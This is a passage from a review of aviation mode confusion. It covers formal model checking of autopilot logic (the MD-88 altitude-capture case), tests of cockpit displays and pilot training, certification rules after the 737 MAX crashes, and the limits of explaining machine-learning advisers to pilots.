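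The autopilot will level the aircraft off if capture is armed or if it is already in ALT CAP. The pilot's expectation is therefore correct whenever:

ideal_capture = (capture_armed OR pitch_mode = alt_cap)

A condition that should hold in every reachable state is called an invariant. Rushby gave both sets of rules and this invariant to Murphi, a search program from Stanford, which found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a 1990s computer:

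| Event | pitch_mode | capture_armed | Will the aircraft level off? | ideal_capture | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | vert_speed | false | No | false | Holds |
| Pilot arms capture | vert_speed | true | Yes | true | Holds |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | alt_cap | false | Yes | true | Holds |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | vert_speed | false | No | true | **Fails** |

These events match those of the simulator flight, except that they leave out the captain's use of IAS mode, which did not affect the outcome. *Murphi busts an altitude* (Palmer, 1999) also used the program to analyse an automation surprise.

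Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, explain the same result with diagrams. They merge the two autopilot states in which the aircraft will level off, because the pilot's model does not distinguish them. If the pilot selects vertical speed from the merged state, the aircraft will sometimes still level off and sometimes not. The 737 MAX's trim system showed the same apparent non-determinism.

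Rushby did not know how closely his rules matched the real autopilot. The simulator flight supports his first result, but his later findings about possible repairs apply only to the simplified machine.

### Repairs that led to new surprises

Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, model the outward behaviour of software and search it for features that contribute to operator mistakes. They had already examined the MD-88 case by hand and proposed a repair, which Rushby translated into his own rules. The repair would keep altitude capture armed during ALT CAP and disarm it only when the autopilot entered altitude hold. The captain could then have turned the wheel without removing the limit on the climb.

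Checking the repaired version with Murphi revealed a different problem. If the pilot arms capture for 5,000 feet and then presses altitude hold at 3,000 because of other traffic, the new rules disarm capture. When the pilot resumes the climb, it has no limit, although the pilot's model still includes one. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this problem, though they had warned that their repair might conflict with other design goals.

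Rushby next changed the rules so that altitude hold would suspend capture without cancelling it. The search found that a second press of the capture button, which normally cancels capture, did not stop the level-off if the autopilot had already entered ALT CAP. Rushby thought the best solution was not obvious, and for simplicity he made the button do nothing during ALT CAP. Murphi searched all seven reachable states of this version and found no disagreement.

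This last result is less reassuring than it looks because the restriction in Rushby's program applies to the whole rule for the button. Pressing it during ALT CAP therefore changes neither the autopilot nor the modelled pilot's expectation. A real pilot might press it and believe the level-off was cancelled. Some pilots in the 737 trainer made a similar assumption about the approach button. The final version matches the expectations of a pilot who has learned that the button does not work during ALT CAP, a mode the original mental model left out.

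The repair could also make the autopilot hard to use. If a pilot selects vertical speed just below the target altitude while capture is still armed, the autopilot might return to ALT CAP almost at once. Leveson and Palmer warned about such rapid switching and suggested that the design might need a way to damp it. Checking the invariant would not reveal the problem, because the pilot would still be correct in expecting the aircraft to level off.

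### A pilot who forgets

Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed, by adding an event called "whoops" that reverses ideal_capture. This produced many disagreements. He then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and had the pilot reset ideal_capture to match the light before every action. He also changed the test to compare the pilot's expectation with the autopilot only after the pilot had acted, since a wrong belief matters most when the pilot relies on it. With these changes, Murphi found no disagreements.

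The test assumes that the pilot always looks at the light and reads it correctly. The result shows that the light provides enough information, but real pilots might not use it. Some pilots in the 747-400 experiment looked at the correct mode label and still did not act.

Rushby's program also treats reading the light and pressing the button as a single step, so the mode cannot change between them. On the simulator flight, the mode apparently did change between the pilot's reading and his action. According to *Palmer’s Kill the Capture Event*, a short outline of the incident, the pilot looked at the altimeter, the vertical speed and the annunciator, then reached for the wheel, but the autopilot changed mode before he touched it. He would have acted on old information even if the annunciator had been perfectly clear.

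The repaired design should help with this, although Rushby did not test it. In the original design, the "ALT" label disappears when the autopilot enters ALT CAP, so a pilot who glanced at it just before the change would be misled just after. In the repaired design, capture stays armed and the label would stay on, so a pilot who had looked a second earlier would still be right that the climb had a limit.

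### Nobody can read a pilot's mental model

The analyst has to write down the pilot's mental model. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, accept that extracting such a model from an individual is difficult and expensive. People learn and forget, and when they perform a task they use only the knowledge that seems relevant, so a description based on an interview with a pilot might not match the model that pilot uses on the next flight.

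Rushby replies that the analyst is looking for bad designs and does not need to know what any particular pilot believes. A generic model is enough, and a training manual is a good source for one, since it is partly meant to give pilots a suitable mental model. The analyst can also start from a simple expectation, such as that a button should turn something on and off. A design that contradicts a belief a sensible pilot could easily hold is worth changing, even if we do not know how many pilots hold that belief.

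In a later passage, which Bredereke and Lankenau quote, Rushby goes further and writes that most reported automation surprises come from automation "so poor that no plausible mental model can represent it accurately". Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, gives an example of automation that comes close to this description, based on work by Asaf Degani and colleagues on the autopilot of a widely used airliner.

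Suppose the aircraft is climbing in vertical speed mode towards 27,000 feet. The autopilot enters capture mode at 25,000 feet, and at 26,000 the pilot selects a new altitude:

| New altitude selected | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| 27,500 ft | Climbs and levels off there |
| 26,500 ft | Climbs and levels off there |
| 25,500 ft | Descends and levels off there |
| 24,500 ft | Climbs without limit |

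This happens because the autopilot stores the altitude at which it entered capture mode, in this case 25,000 feet. If the new altitude is above the stored altitude, the aircraft goes to it, even if it has to descend to get there. If the new altitude is below the stored altitude, the autopilot returns to vertical speed mode and keeps climbing. The display does not show the stored altitude, and Rushby writes that pilots do not know it exists.

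A pilot who had seen only the first three results would reasonably conclude that the aircraft always goes to the selected altitude, but in the fourth case it does not. The training manual instead says that changing the altitude during capture returns the autopilot to vertical speed mode. This implies the aircraft will keep climbing if it has already passed the new altitude, which is right for 24,500 feet but wrong for 25,500. Murphi found failures in both models.

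In 1989 a crew climbing to 27,000 feet had reached 26,500 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer selected 24,000, but the autopilot was already in capture mode, and the aircraft continued to climb at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was by then 28,500 feet. Mauro and colleagues' questionnaire included a similar event, which many pilots could not explain.

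Rushby concludes that no mental model based on the information available to the pilot could follow this autopilot. A pilot who learned the rule could in theory note the altitude whenever the capture label appeared and remember it until the aircraft levelled off. But this is a lot to expect of someone busy flying, and the pilots had not been told the rule. The design was clearly bad, even if we do not know exactly what the 1989 crew believed.

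The claim about most automation surprises is harder to accept. A pilot can predict the MD-88 autopilot by learning one extra rule, which is that selecting vertical speed during ALT CAP removes the altitude limit. The autothrottle rule that many pilots missed in the 737 trainer is also easy to state. If an analyst had based the pilot's model on an accurate description of that rule, a search for mismatches would have found none, because the pilots had failed to remember or apply the rule.

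If the search finds no mismatch, this shows only that the design is consistent with the mental model the analyst tested. Finding a mismatch is also easier when the analyst chooses the model after an incident, and Rushby already knew how the MD-88 captain had been surprised. A stronger test would be to write the model from the manual first and see whether the search predicted surprises that pilots later reported. Rushby suggests making such models more realistic by leaving out rules that pilots seldom use, since research by Javaux and Polson indicates that people simplify in this way.

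### Methods that ask a different question

Leveson's method does not require choosing a mental model. She and her colleagues check a system's design against a list of about 15 features that tend to cause mode errors. Bredereke and Lankenau group these features into six categories, which are ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, missing feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. In the MD-88 case, Leveson and Palmer used the list to identify the automatic change to ALT CAP.

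A reviewer can use the list to decide where to look, but many of the features on it are usually harmless. Even an ordinary climb involves indirect mode changes, and the reviewer has to judge which of them could mislead a pilot. Rushby's search is more specific because it produces a sequence of events and the expectation they would violate. But if the analyst assumes that the pilot's model is unrealistically complete, the search can miss problems that a reviewer would find with the list.

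Degani and Heymann also compare the machine with the user's model, but they ask whether the display and the user's model are sufficient for what the user is trying to do. The cruise control in Degani's car failed this test for a driver who wanted to coast. A driver who only needed to know whether the headlights were on would not have had this problem. They also proposed an algorithm for working out the interface and the contents of the user manual from a description of the machine.

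Bredereke and Lankenau wanted a more exact definition of mode confusion. Rushby's invariant requires the pilot's expectation and the autopilot's behaviour to match exactly, which they argue is stricter than necessary. A pilot might know that the aircraft will begin to level off somewhere in the last thousand feet, but not exactly where. Any starting point in that range would fit the pilot's expectation.

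They express this using *refinement*, a relation between a specification and a system that implements it. The pilot's mental model acts as the specification. The machine satisfies it if it does nothing that the model rules out and never fails to do something that the model requires. The comparison takes account of the senses as well:

what the pilot perceives of the machine **must refine** what the pilot expects to perceive

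Bredereke and Lankenau call it a mode confusion when this relation fails for behaviour that matters to safety. They identify four possible causes: the pilot may have wrong knowledge of the machine, simplify that knowledge badly, miss or misread a signal, or make a slip while working out what will happen next. The Asiana pilot at San Francisco misunderstood what HOLD did (the first cause) and missed the label (the third).

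Under this definition, a pilot who thought the aircraft might do anything would never be surprised. Bredereke and Lankenau recognise that such uncertainty can cause trouble indirectly, because a person tracking many possibilities may make mistakes. But the definition alone does not ensure that the pilot knows enough to fly safely, so it would be useful to add Moses and Shamo's requirement that knowledge be adequate as well as true.

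Bredereke and Lankenau tried their approach on a motorised wheelchair that automatically changes mode to steer around obstacles. The rider might not notice the change and would probably keep the joystick in the same position, so the wheelchair would continue in the wrong direction after passing the obstacle. The designers added a function that returns it to its original heading. Steering a wheelchair is less demanding than flying, but the problem is similar to the MD-88's because an automatic mode change alters the effect of an ordinary control input.

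Bolton and Bass (2010) model the user's actions in more detail. In *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, they combine separate models of a person's goals, the steps of the task, the interface, the automation and the surroundings. An analyst can use such a model to examine what happens when someone follows a procedure, whereas Rushby's simulated pilot can press any button at any time.

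### Inferring a belief from an action

Rushby starts with a belief and looks for actions that will lead to a surprise. In *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, Ahrenbach (2017) instead starts with an unsafe action and infers what the pilot did not know. He uses epistemic logic, which has symbols for "knows" and "believes". His main example is the moment on Air France 447 when the pilot flying pulled the nose up after the airspeed readings failed.

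Ahrenbach treats a hard nose-up input as safe only if the aircraft is in normal law and the instruments agree on a cruising airspeed. In fact the aircraft was in alternate law and the airspeeds disagreed. The argument is as follows:

1. The pilot pulled the nose up hard.
2. A pilot acts only if he believes the action is safe, so he believed that the conditions for safety were met.
3. They were not met, so he did not know that they were, because nobody can know something false.
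4. Anyone who believes something also believes that he knows it.
5. The pilot therefore did not know that he lacked this knowledge.

If K means "the pilot knows" and S means "the conditions for safety are met", the conclusion is:

NOT K(S) **and** NOT K(NOT K(S))

Ahrenbach checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. This is good evidence that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. The second step is doubtful for a startled pilot, who may pull back before forming any belief about the control law. Ahrenbach writes that a mistaken belief in normal law is the only explanation for the input, but the BEA also considered startle. The assumption also fails for crews who knowingly take risks, such as the Learjet pilots who disabled their terrain warning.

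He proposes using the logic in a monitor that would infer what a pilot had overlooked and dim less important displays until the pilot corrected the input. The monitor would work only if it identified the right gap in the pilot's knowledge. If the pilot had pulled back because he was in shock or thought the aircraft was descending, directing his attention to the control law might delay the correction further.

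### From a possible surprise to a likely one

A search can report sequences that could never happen. For example, Rushby's rules allow the aircraft to reach the selected altitude before getting near it. He left such sequences in deliberately because they cannot hide a violation of the invariant. If the search finds no violation, a more realistic version of the same rules will not produce one either. If it does find one, the analyst has to check whether the sequence is physically possible and, if not, add detail to the model.

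A sequence of events may be possible but unimportant. In one of Rushby's tests, the remaining disagreement between pilot and machine occurred when a forgetful pilot had the wrong expectation as the aircraft neared its target altitude. Rushby disregarded it because the pilot would look at the light before doing anything. That is reasonable for a pilot who is about to press a button, but the wrong expectation could also lead a pilot not to act. A test that compares the pilot's expectation with the machine's state only after an action would miss this.

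The models also do not represent elapsed time, so turning the wheel a tenth of a second after the mode change is equivalent to turning it ten seconds after. A real pilot could not notice the change in a tenth of a second but might well notice it in ten seconds. Rushby acknowledges that the method does not cover excessive demands on attention or difficulty in recalling the right mental model. Bredereke and Lankenau summarise a further criticism by Hourizi and Johnson, that people tend to look for signs that confirm the mode they expect.

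The search tries every sequence once, so it does not show how often any of them would occur. Palmer's study cannot provide a rate either, because it had only 22 crews and some of the flights were in the DC-9. Recorded flight data could show how often pilots change the vertical speed during altitude capture. Researchers would then need to learn how many of those pilots expected the aircraft to keep its altitude limit, perhaps by giving a group of them the same sequence in a simulator.

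The two kinds of testing are therefore best used together. A simulator session includes real attention and timing but covers only a few of the possible sequences. Rushby argues, from experience with computer hardware and communication protocols, that searching a simplified model completely usually finds more faults than testing part of the real system. His examples had 7 to 14 states, so they do not prove that this holds for a complete autopilot, though programs that perform such searches routinely cover tens of millions of states.

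*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reviewed these methods for possible use in future aircraft, including airliners with a single pilot. Wang and Pinto found that some analyses of mode confusion still represented the pilot only as a source of inputs to the machine. Others included a mental model, but an accurate one remained difficult to obtain. One proposal was to build the model from questionnaires and refine it to the smallest one with which a pilot could operate safely.

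The survey also found few tools that connected these models to the programs that check them, and little support for uncertainty. Some researchers had used probabilistic model checking to calculate the chance that human errors would lead to a failure. To apply this to the MD-88, an analyst would have to observe pilots to estimate the probability that a pilot turns the wheel during capture and the probability that he fails to notice the missing limit in time.

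## Tests of better displays, training and certification rules

Leveson and Palmer's repair to the MD-88 would have changed what the autopilot does. Other researchers tried to make the automation easier for pilots to follow without changing it, by improving displays or training. They mostly tested these remedies by questioning pilots in a simulator, so there is more evidence that the remedies help pilots understand the automation than that they prevent accidents.

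### Labels that state the aim

Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, redesigned the annunciator of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner. They first surveyed MD-11 pilots at Federal Express. Of the 203 who replied, 64% said the aircraft at least occasionally slowed too early in a descent or approach, and only 23% thought they needed no further training in interpreting the annunciator. The 37% response rate was good for a postal survey, but pilots with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

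In PROF (short for "profile"), its fully automatic vertical mode, the MD-11 uses 289 rules to choose its targets and its way of controlling speed and height. The original annunciator displayed only the outcome. "PITCH" meant that the elevators were holding the speed, and "IDLE" that the engines were at idle. The two labels appeared together in more than three different situations, and pilots had to work out from other displays which one they were in. Two of these situations looked like this:

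| Situation | Original annunciation | Redesigned annunciation |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft has had to fly past the planned start of its descent | 355 PITCH / NAV1 / IDLE 14000 | 355 / NAV1 / LATE DESCENT 14000 |
| The planned path is too steep for the aircraft to follow at the planned speed | 340 PITCH / NAV1 / IDLE 14000 | 340 / NAV1 / DESCENT OVERSPEED 14000 |

In a late descent, the automation accelerates to about ten knots below the maximum speed to return to the planned path as quickly as it can. The pilot should expect the extra speed and be ready for the aircraft to miss an altitude restriction. In the other case, the automation holds its speed and waits for the planned path to become shallower. On the original display, only the speed target differed between the two.

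Twenty-seven MD-11 pilots tested the redesign in three groups. The first group flew with the original display and had no extra training. The second took a laptop lesson of up to two hours the night before, on how to infer the aircraft's behaviour from the labels, and flew with the original display. The third took the same lesson, illustrated with the new display, and flew with that display.

Each pilot flew a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle and stayed in PROF as long as possible. The experimenters stopped the flight at eight points and gave the pilot a written quiz about what the aircraft was doing and what it would do next. The pilot also set a slide-rule device to the annunciation he or she expected after the next event.

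| Average score | New display and lesson | Lesson only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the next annunciation | 91% | 86% | 79% |
| Quiz on the current situation | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Quiz on the next situation | 83% | 77% | 79% |

The pilots with the new display did significantly better than the untrained group at setting the next annunciation and on the quiz about the current situation. Greater experience on the aircraft does not explain this, because the pilots with the new display averaged 604 hours on the MD-11, compared with 1,672 in the untrained group.

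The display's share of the gain is harder to determine. Nobody used it without the lesson, so its contribution is the difference between the first two columns. Feary and colleagues report a significant difference between those groups on the slide-rule task, but the task was easier with the new display because its users had to choose one label for the aircraft's vertical behaviour instead of two. The quiz sheets also used the new display's wording, so pilots in the other groups had to translate from the labels they knew. Feary and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

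Stopping the flight to ask a question also directs the pilot's attention to the automation, so the MD-11 test could not show whether a busy pilot would read "LATE DESCENT". In the 747-400 experiment, nine pilots looked at a correct label during flight and did not act on it. "LATE DESCENT" might still help a pilot who reads a label without understanding it.

Most pilots wanted the new display on their own aircraft, but several were uncomfortable that it no longer showed whether the elevators or the engines were controlling the speed. This objection is serious because the Asiana pilot at San Francisco needed to know that the autothrottle was not holding his speed, and "DESCENT" alone would not have shown him this. Feary and colleagues thought they could easily put the information back. They left the partly automatic modes, in which the pilot supplies some of the targets, for later work. Pilots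 find these modes more troublesome than PROF.

### Seven modes, or an extra screen

Boorman and Mumaw's redesign at Boeing was more ambitious because it replaced the modes themselves. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, direction and height. Rosenkrans describes a Boeing design with seven, which would cover everything from taxiing to landing. Its labels, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN", describe the flight path, and each automatic method matches something pilots do by hand. The display distinguishes targets stored in the flight management system from those on the control panel, and draws a preview line as the pilot enters a new target.

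Approach and go-around would use the same modes as the rest of the flight. Pilots would then presumably not need to remember a special way of leaving an approach, which many of the pilots in the 737 trainer did not know. Rosenkrans mentions that Boeing tested prototypes but gives no scores, so we cannot compare the design's benefit with that of the MD-11 labels.

Mumaw (2021), in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, writes that a handful of redesigns have removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors, but that the interfaces of the newest airliners have changed little. He attributes this to manufacturers' economic incentives to avoid certification risk and extra training costs, and to keep a common type rating, which lets pilots qualified on one version of an aircraft fly another.

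Mumaw's "plan B" is an interpreter display, an additional screen that airlines could fit to existing aircraft. It would use simple graphics to show what the autoflight system is doing and will do next. The original annunciator would stay, so the change should be easier to certify, but pilots would have one more display to monitor. Mumaw reports only initial evaluation of the idea.

Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, including Mumaw, tested a display with a similar purpose, called "Automation Does What?", in *Evaluation of onboard system state and path awareness technologies during transport operations* (2020). They compared it with a simulated cockpit modelled on the Boeing 787, using guided discussion and pilots' comments. These methods can show whether a display makes sense to pilots, but pilots who like a display can still misread it.

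NASA has also tested a path-prediction display, which Etherington, Kramer and colleagues describe in *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State*. The system calculates where the automation, as currently set, will take the aircraft over the next five minutes. It draws the predicted path as a green line beside the magenta line of the planned route and marks the points where the mode will change.

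They give the example of a descent towards New York. The plan is to descend at about 290 knots and slow to 250 just before a waypoint, which the aircraft must cross at 11,000 feet. A controller then tells the crew to slow down early. The aircraft descends less steeply while it slows, so it ends up above the planned path. The existing display extends the current angle of descent as a straight line, which suggests that the aircraft will cross the waypoint too high. Pilots almost always respond by extending the speedbrakes. But with its engines at idle, the aircraft will descend more steeply at 250 knots than at 290, so it would have met the restriction without them. The green line shows the two paths meeting at the waypoint.

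Ten crews from three US airlines flew with the system in a simulator. They rated it just below "very acceptable" on a seven-point scale and reported no extra workload. The published findings do not include a test of whether the display helped pilots predict what the automation would do. The crews had already watched a video of the same arrival, with the same instruction to slow down, and had flown it in practice, so their reactions are weak evidence of how they would use the green line in an unfamiliar situation.

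The prediction assumes that the settings stay the same. It updates immediately when a pilot changes them, but it cannot include an instruction that the controller has not yet given. It could still help with the kind of problem that puzzled most pilots in Mauro and colleagues' questionnaire, in which a correctly programmed descent missed its altitude restrictions.

Airlines can already buy part of this display. Boeing developed a side view of the planned path as an option for the 737 in 2003, and similar views are available on the 777, the 787 and the Airbus A350. These views show the planned path and the current angle of descent, but not the path the automation will actually fly.

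### Teaching procedures or teaching how it works

Pilots can select a mode and read its label correctly without knowing the mode's limitations. In February 2007, a Boeing 757 crew at 10,000 feet received clearance for an approach. The first officer set 6,100 feet on the panel and selected flight level change. That mode flies to the panel altitude regardless of altitude restrictions along the way, according to the captain's report, which Rosenkrans quotes. The aircraft had descended to about 9,400 feet when the captain told the first officer to pull up. It was just short of a point it should have crossed at or above 10,000 feet. Calling out "flight level change" would not have warned the crew unless they also remembered this limitation.

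Hutchins (1992), cited by Feary and colleagues, found that airlines usually taught one method for each task, much of it by rote, and did not ordinarily teach the alternatives or how they interacted. He thought that starting with a conceptual account of the aircraft would shorten training and help pilots remember it, because they could fit new details into a framework they already understood.

This is plausible, but the MD-11 experiment offers little support for it. The lesson explained the automation's behaviour, and pilots who received only the lesson did not score significantly better than those who received none. Their averages were higher on two of the measures above and slightly lower on the third. With about nine pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement. It also compared the lesson with no lesson, so it did not test whether explanation works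 better than the same amount of drill.

Feary and colleagues also cite a computer-based lesson by Crowther and colleagues (1994), which showed the aircraft's vertical path together with its current and future modes. The results suggested that the lesson made pilots more aware of the modes. It may have helped partly because students could see the consequence of a rule as well as read the rule.

Abbott reports in *The Evaluation of Two CDU Concepts and Their Effects on FMS Training* that a large part of the training for a computerised cockpit goes to the flight management system. Abbott tested whether the design of the system's keyboard and screen affects how well pilots learn. If it does, poor design causes some of the problems blamed on training, and longer courses would be an expensive way to deal with them.

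Pilots also need to be able to use what they know when they don't expect to. The crew of Air France 447 had practised stalls knowing that they were coming. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman and colleagues, 2018) compared this kind of predictable practice with varied, unpredictable practice. Twenty pilots, ten in each group, practised dealing with control failures in a simulated aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. All 20 then faced a surprise in which they had to apply what they had learned.

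The pilots whose practice was unpredictable took longer to identify failures during training, but they understood and handled the final surprise better. An instructor who judged the two groups only by their practice sessions could have preferred the less effective method. The result is better evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar event than any display test provides. However, the failures affected how the aircraft handled, so the result may not apply to a misunderstood autopilot mode. It also does not show how long the benefit lasts, which matters because airline pilots may go years between real surprises like this.

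### The cost of simpler automation

The PARC/CAST working group regarded training and crew procedures as near-term measures. For the longer term, its 2013 report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, recommends that equipment designers reduce the number and complexity of modes from the pilot's point of view and give better feedback when modes change.

Honeywell had a similar aim. The company told the FlightGlobal journalist Norris that flight management systems were hard to use because of their functions rather than their interface. It proposed a set of actions and targets that matched air traffic control instructions, so that a pilot could enter an instruction more or less as the controller gave it. Honeywell called the proposal "just a concept, not even a prototype".

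Changing the labels is cheaper than changing the functions, but it helps pilots less. The MD-11 redesign described the automation's behaviour in eight phrases but kept the rules for choosing between behaviours. A pilot could learn all eight phrases and still not know when the aircraft would switch from one behaviour to another.

Removing rules would make the automation easier to predict, but some of them are useful. If designers merged the MD-11's late descent with its overspeed descent, for example, pilots would have one less behaviour to learn. But the aircraft has to fly fast in a late descent to get back to the planned path, and has to hold its speed down in an overspeed descent, so a single speed target would work badly for one of them.

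In other cases, the complexity comes from a protection that works in only some modes. Rosenkrans reports a Boeing warning about turns at cruising altitude, where too much bank can demand more thrust than the engines have. The autopilot limits the bank to prevent this when it is following the stored route, but not in heading select, which crews often use to steer around storms. Boeing described the practice of turning the bank selector down to ten degrees in cruise, which works if the pilot remembers to do it. Giving both modes the same protection would remove this inconsistency, but it would also leave crews less free to turn sharply away from a storm, and certifying the change would cost money.

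Airlines also have to consider pilots who fly both old and new versions of an aircraft. A pilot who sees "PITCH" and "IDLE" in one version and "LATE DESCENT" in the other has to remember two sets of labels, and could make new mistakes while the airline flies both. Extra training would reduce this risk, but it would also reduce the savings from a common type rating. Keeping new versions similar to old ones has risks too, as with MCAS, which Boeing added to the 737 MAX to make it handle like earlier 737s.

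### From better answers to fewer accidents

None of these experiments measured accidents, and accidents are too rare for an airline to test a display by counting them. Suppose that mode confusion causes one fatal accident in ten million flights, and that a new display prevents all of them. After ten million flights with the new display, there would have been no such accident. But the chance of seeing none with the old display would be:

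e⁻¹ = 37%

The airline would need about 30 million flights without an accident to bring that chance down to 5%. By then it would probably have changed its training, procedures and aircraft as well.

Cockpit observers could provide an answer much sooner. Crews mishandle the modes during climb or descent on about 5% of flights, according to the estimate from the LOSA audits. If a new display halved this rate, observers would need to watch roughly 900 flights with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a study is practical, since PARC/CAST had data from ten times as many observed flights. It would provide stronger evidence than a simulator quiz because pilots would be doing their ordinary work without being interrupted by questions.

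Clearly reducing such errors might not reduce accidents by as much. At Nagoya, the captain correctly named the mode but could not get out of it. A display that made the mode easier to identify might not have helped him, but an autopilot that disconnected when a pilot pushed firmly on the control column very probably would have.

### What certification requires

Regulators must decide whether a cockpit is acceptable before it has an accident record. In 2006, the FAA replaced its 1964 autopilot standard with a new version of section 25.1329, which covers flight guidance systems and is harmonised with European rules. According to Flight Safety Foundation (2006), such a system must not cause an unsafe reduction in airspeed or create a potential hazard when a pilot tries to override it. Its designers must also minimise crew errors and confusion about its behaviour.

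The provision on overriding addresses the kind of conflict that occurred at Nagoya. The requirement to minimise confusion is harder to enforce because it sets no acceptable rate of error. The FAA makes it more concrete by asking manufacturers to consider mistakes pilots have made before. For example, some pilots have confused the speed and heading knobs because they were too similar in shape and position, and others have changed mode by accident because a switch moved too easily.

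Rosenkrans also quotes an incident from February 2007, when a DC-9 first officer was cleaning the throttles and autopilot panel with a wet wipe at 34,000 feet. The first officer knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold into a climb. Light turbulence hid the change, and the aircraft rose about 300 feet before the first officer brought it back down. A stiffer switch might have prevented this, which knowing every rule of the autopilot would not have done.

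The FAA's guidance also says that an audible alert may be appropriate when the autopilot is making a sustained correction, for example because of ice, uneven fuel or unequal thrust. Some specialists call this "bark before bite", because the alert warns the pilot before the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects. Such an alert is close to the feedback Norman wanted after the 1987 fuel leak.

Section 25.1302 applies more widely, to the equipment that pilots use in the cockpit. European regulators adopted their version first, and the United States followed in 2013. Equipment behaviour that matters to operating the aircraft must be predictable and unambiguous, and must let the crew intervene appropriately. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help pilots manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make. Under this rule, a manufacturer would struggle to defend the autopilot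 with the hidden stored altitude that Rushby analysed.

A manufacturer still has to look for such behaviour, and a trial with a few crews can miss it. The A320's certification trials did not expose the risk of confusing an angle with a vertical speed. Formal searches can help. Rosenkrans describes a partial analysis, by NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins, of a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance. The analysis found hidden modes, pilot inputs that had no effect, and surprising ways of entering and leaving modes.

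The FAA's 2022 guidance for airlines, *Flightpath Management*, recommends training pilots to manage the flight path both by hand and through the automation, and to monitor it in either case. The guidance is advisory, so airlines can keep their existing training courses.

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. It calls for realistic pilot response times in safety assessments of significant design changes. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can change an airliner's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. These provisions address what the regulator knows and assumes, but pilots still depend on the resulting manuals, training and displays.

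The act also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying any airliner without a crew-alerting system that distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to deal with first. The 737's older design did not meet this standard. In December 2022, before the FAA had certified the 737-7 and 737-10, Congress exempted applications that manufacturers had submitted before the act became law.

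In exchange, Congress required the 737 MAX family to have a calculated angle of attack to check against the sensors and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed alerts. Both changes address problems that the Lion Air crew faced. New aircraft must have them from one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, and aircraft already in service from three years after.

It is hard to judge how much the exemption reduced safety. A modern alerting system might have put the Lion Air crew's messages in a more useful order. But Air France 447 had a screen that ranked its messages, and the crew watched the order change without ever seeing a message that the airspeed readings were unreliable.

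## Machine-learning systems in the cockpit

Engineers wrote the modes, limits and protection rules behind the accidents described so far, so someone could in principle have listed them for the pilots. In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples and a way of scoring its answers, and the program adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the answers are good enough. Nobody chooses the weights one by one, and an engineer cannot work out what the system will do by reading them.

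The label "VNAV ALT" on an annunciator corresponds to a definite setting inside the autopilot. A pilot may miss or misunderstand the label, but a manual can explain the setting. A neural network may have no comparable setting. Its designers can choose final categories that suit a pilot, such as "runway" and "no runway", but the intermediate steps have no names. MYCIN, a rule-based medical program, had no entry for leukopenia, but its developers could have added one. The developers of a neural network would first have to find out whether any pattern in its numbers corresponded to leukopenia.

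### Advice on where to divert

Suppose a passenger falls seriously ill and the crew must choose between two airports. Airport A is 15 minutes away, with a crosswind of 28 knots, and airport B is 25 minutes away with almost no wind. A simple rule-based adviser rejects any airport where the crosswind is above 25 knots, then picks the nearest of the rest. A learned adviser is a network trained on thousands of past diversions, which gives each airport a score. Both recommend B, but their designers could show the crew different things:

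| What the crew want to know | Rule-based adviser | Learned adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Why B? | The crosswind at A is above the limit, and B is the nearest airport left | B scores 0.71 and A scores 0.29 |
| What would change the advice? | A crosswind of 25 knots or less at A | Unknown until the software reruns the network with other values; it might find that the order reverses at 21 knots |
| What might the advice have missed? | Anything without a rule, such as the distance to a hospital | Anything missing from the inputs, or too rare in the past diversions |

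The 0.71 can be read as the share of similar past cases in which crews chose B, but only if the designers have checked the scores against real frequencies. It does not mean that B has a 71% chance of being the right choice.

The 21-knot figure is more useful, but it applies only to this flight. It could change with a heavier aircraft or a wet runway. A pilot who remembered "it switches at 21 knots" could explain one recommendation accurately but would still have a poor mental model of the adviser.

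The learned adviser could still give better advice. The rule-based one would send the aircraft to A when the crosswind is 25 knots and to B when it is 26, although the danger is nearly the same. A network can weigh the wind against the patient's condition if the training data include both. Designers can also combine the two methods, using a rule to reject airports where the crosswind exceeds the limit and a network to rank the rest. The crew can then learn the limit, but the ranking remains hard to predict.

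Runway detection differs because it is very hard to write rules for identifying a runway in a camera image. The crew may not need to know how a neural network found the runway, since in clear weather they can check by looking out of the window, but they lose that check in haze or darkness, when the detector would help most.

### A display of what the system has learned

In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to show pilots what a system had learned. Their software monitors the position sensors of an aircraft flying over a city, where tall buildings can make GPS unreliable. It compares GPS with lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and with an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's movement. If the sensors disagree, it can alert the pilot, who accepts or rejects the alert.

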